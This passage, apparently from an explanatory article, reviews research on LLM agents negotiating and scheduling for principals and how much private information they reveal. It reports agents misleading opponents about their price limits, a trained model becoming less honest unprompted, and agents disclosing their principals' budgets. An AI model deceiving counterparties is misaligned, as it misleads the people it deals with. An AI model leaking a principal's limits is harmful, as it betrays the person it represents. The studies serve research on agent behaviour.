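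In other experiments, agents misled their opponents about their limits instead of revealing them. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had pairs of agents haggle over cheap goods such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both agents simultaneously named a price and sent a message. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Each agent knew its own limit and, depending on the condition, either the other's exact limit or only the range it came from.

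Another language model rated each informed agent's honesty about its own limit on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), where 1 meant misleading but technically true and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one agent knew both limits, that agent averaged 1.0 to 1.3 in all five models tested. A seller with a limit of $1.29, for example, called $1.95 a fair price. The uninformed agents were slightly credulous, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a scale where 2 meant evaluating claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. A second judge rated more messages as outright lies, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

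The choice of model can't fully explain why these agents concealed limits that Liu's agents revealed, because Qwen3.5-9B took part in both studies. It disclosed its limit in 40% of Liu's negotiations, but in the haggling experiment it misled its opponents about as much as the other models did. It could reason at length before answering in the haggling experiment but not in Liu's negotiations. The haggling experiment was also a plain contest over price, with no complaint to explain or documents to share.

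### The cost depends on the opponent

Liu's counterparty follows fixed rules and exploits every disclosure. If an agent states its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that and doesn't change its offer again. Liu scored deals on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal available to an agent that keeps its principal's instructions and secrets. The rule-based agent averaged 0.70. Adding one sentence that stated its limit lowered its average to 0.

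Liu then added such a sentence to the first message of two language-model agents. Among negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the sentence, and in which the agent hadn't originally disclosed its limit, the average result fell by about 0.3. These agents lost less than the rule-based one because their deals were already worse. Keeping its limit secret isn't enough to make an agent a good negotiator. Even the model with the highest success rate, which disclosed its limit in only 2% of negotiations, averaged just 0.32.

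These figures show how much disclosure hurts an agent when its opponent knows how to use the information. But agents that negotiated against other language models often did no worse when their opponents knew their preferences, and some did better.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) studied a car sale with ten terms: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service and accessories. Each agent's private utility was a weighted sum over these terms, with weights drawn at random. A utility of 0 was as good as walking away, and 1 was the agent's ideal contract. Some agents also received a list of the other side's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The prompt told these agents to use the list for their own benefit, to give nothing away for free, and to leave the other side just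 enough to accept.

There were 100 negotiations in each condition, with the model Qwen3-235B on both sides.

| Who saw the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Giving the seller a list of the buyer's priorities raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, even though the seller could have used the list to look for the contract it liked best among those the buyer would still accept. Judging by the standard errors, the buyer's gain is too large to be chance, but the seller's loss could be.

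The averages appear to cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. If each failure counts as 0, the buyer's average hardly changes when the seller is informed (0.57 before and 0.56 after), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The buyer's disclosure loss is then close to zero instead of clearly negative. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 when the seller was informed, and there were no more failures than when the seller was uninformed. That buyer therefore gained whether or not failures are included in the average. The seller again did not profit.

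### Why informed agents gave ground

The sellers hadn't misunderstood what the buyers wanted. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs from the reasoning it wrote before each message, and compared them with the other side's five largest weights. A belief counted as correct only if it also had the right direction. By the middle of the negotiation, informed buyers were right more than 70% of the time, while informed sellers learned more slowly. Even agents without the list did better than chance, so they had inferred some of the other side's priorities from the conversation alone, without an explicit procedure like the Bayesian updating in earlier negotiation programs.

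The agents failed when they turned these beliefs into offers. For every turn in which an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, Cosentino and colleagues checked whether the offer also improved the terms that mattered most to the agent. On average it didn't, and it often made those terms worse. Sellers were especially accommodating. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got what it wanted in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. Sellers that gave in on the model or interior got almost the same price as those that didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

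Information about the buyer's priorities therefore let the seller choose its concessions more precisely. Buyers running on Qwen3-235B tended to withhold the terms they inferred the seller preferred, while those running on DeepSeek-R1 were accommodating, as the seller was.

Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price also closely followed the first price anyone mentioned and had little to do with how much either side cared about money. Cosentino and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to adjust from the first number instead of working out a good deal. They didn't set the opening price at random, so another factor that affected both prices may partly explain the link.

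The general instructions may have contributed to the sellers' behaviour. These instructions told every agent that reaching a deal was important and that it should seriously consider any reasonable offer. An agent that received the list of priorities then had to reconcile this advice with the advice to concede nothing without getting something in return.

Cosentino and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a trade plan. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to concede, something to demand in return, and the resulting package. When both sides were informed, the plan raised the share of negotiations that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%. The plan didn't bring the contracts closer to efficiency, although informing both sides had.

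The plans often made sense individually but worked against each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a trade-in value of $7,000. The seller replied by offering accessories if the trade-in value went back to $5,000. Both proposed trades, but neither built on the other's offer.

### Newer models and training for profit

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are well behind the models of late 2026. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the same surprising pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are also no longer the strongest. The table shows the buyer's share of the available gain in their haggling experiment. The same model played both buyer and seller, with 80 negotiations in each condition.

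| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 70% | 32% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 69% | 35% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 66% | 37% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 59% | 33% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 58% | 35% | 56% |

In every model, when the buyer didn't know the seller's limit, telling the seller the buyer's limit raised the buyer's share by 15 to 18 percentage points. Telling only the buyer the seller's limit helped the seller in the same way. Failed negotiations can't account for the result, because almost all these negotiations ended in a deal and the averages count failed ones as 0.

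Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer two explanations. First, an agent that doesn't know its opponent's limit assumes the limit might be very favourable. If a rice seller's limit could be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10, an uninformed buyer might open at $1.30 even though the true limit is $1.80. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of negotiations, compared with 5% to 7% when both sides knew the limits. Not knowing the limit had the same effect as committing to a tough position. Second, informed agents opened a little more gently than under full information and conceded more, even though they sent misleading messages.

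The messages account for only part of this. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages, so that GPT-5.2 agents saw only each other's prices, the uninformed buyer's advantage fell by about half, while the uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed.

The pattern may not carry over to other negotiations. In this experiment, the two agents' limits came from ranges that never overlapped, so a deal was always possible and an extreme opening was fairly safe. An extreme opening would be riskier for an uninformed agent whose opponent might walk away. Each negotiation also paired a model with itself, and a more aggressive opponent could have used its knowledge better.

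Training can produce such an opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the gain. They first trained it only as a buyer, against an untrained seller. Depending on the training method, training raised the buyer's share by 10 to 14 percentage points when neither side knew the other's limit, and by 34 to 37 points when only the buyer knew both limits. The buyer evidently became better at using its knowledge of the seller. It also became less honest, although it was not explicitly rewarded for deception.

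Training the model as a seller had similar effects. With one training method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit when only the seller was informed, so buyers lost money by trading. Training one model to play both roles against itself made the seller more aggressive and led to fewer deals, which reduced the total gain by up to 14% of the available gain.

An agent that reveals its principal's limit may get a better price from an untrained language model but a much worse one from a trained model or a fixed program. The agent usually can't tell which kind of opponent it faces.

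### When silence leaves others with the cost

Agents can also reveal too little. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of five scheduling assistants, each with a private calendar. The assistants had to arrange five meetings, one after another, each involving three of them. Most slots were already taken, and moving an existing errand carried a penalty of 1, 2 or 3.

Suppose a meeting could take place at ten or at two. At ten, one person would have to move a haircut, which has an inconvenience score of 1. At two, another would have to move a medical appointment, which has a score of 3. If both assistants say only that their principals are busy, the group can't tell that ten is the better choice. The assistants need to share only which commitment is easier to move, not what the commitments are.

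Zou and colleagues compared seven language models in mixed groups. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its principals' calendars. It proposed times and reported availability about as often as the others, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages examined, compared with 29.2% for the other models. Its principals had an average excess cost of 1.49 relative to the best possible schedule, compared with averages of 0.24 to 0.59 for the other models. It also did worst on fairness, measured by how far each person's excess burden was from the group's average.

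Revealing less didn't always have this effect. Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less overall but had the lowest excess cost and the fairest results, although it scheduled only about as many meetings as GPT-5.4 Mini. The effect seems to depend on which information an assistant withholds. The instructions also forbade the assistants to share their full costs and told them to describe difficulty only in general terms, and GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed these instructions more strictly.

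A conventional scheduling program gives cleaner evidence, because Zou and colleagues could change how much weight it gave to privacy. When set to favour good schedules, it arranged 99% of meetings, with an excess cost of 0.46. At its most private setting, it revealed nothing by their measure but arranged only 49%, with an excess cost of 2.08. The researchers assume every assistant reports truthfully. If an assistant could exaggerate its costs to make others move their errands, openness about costs would be less useful.

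### Markets with real goods

The experiments so far used invented principals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell belongings for them. An AI interviewer asked each person what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The agents then negotiated without checking back with them. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods afterwards.

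Some agents stated how much they could spend. One said it had up to $100 for a bicycle. A seller asked $75 for a worn folding bike, and they settled on $65. Another agent offered $3 for some ping-pong balls and said it could spend anything under $5. Anthropic didn't measure how often agents did this or how much it cost them. The bicycle seller may not have learned much from the announcement, since every participant had a budget of $100. The participants were also colleagues trading household items, so they had little reason to exploit each other.

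The quality of the agent affected prices. Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with a median price of $12. People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, and they rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. A principal's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an agent has protected their interests. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' asking prices.

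Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how well agents predicted the preferences of the people they represented. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. They also ranked ten books themselves, and their rankings agreed with their agents' on 61% of pairs of books, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

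The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their principals. In a friendly market like this one, an agent may gain more by asking its principal further questions than by hiding the answers from others.
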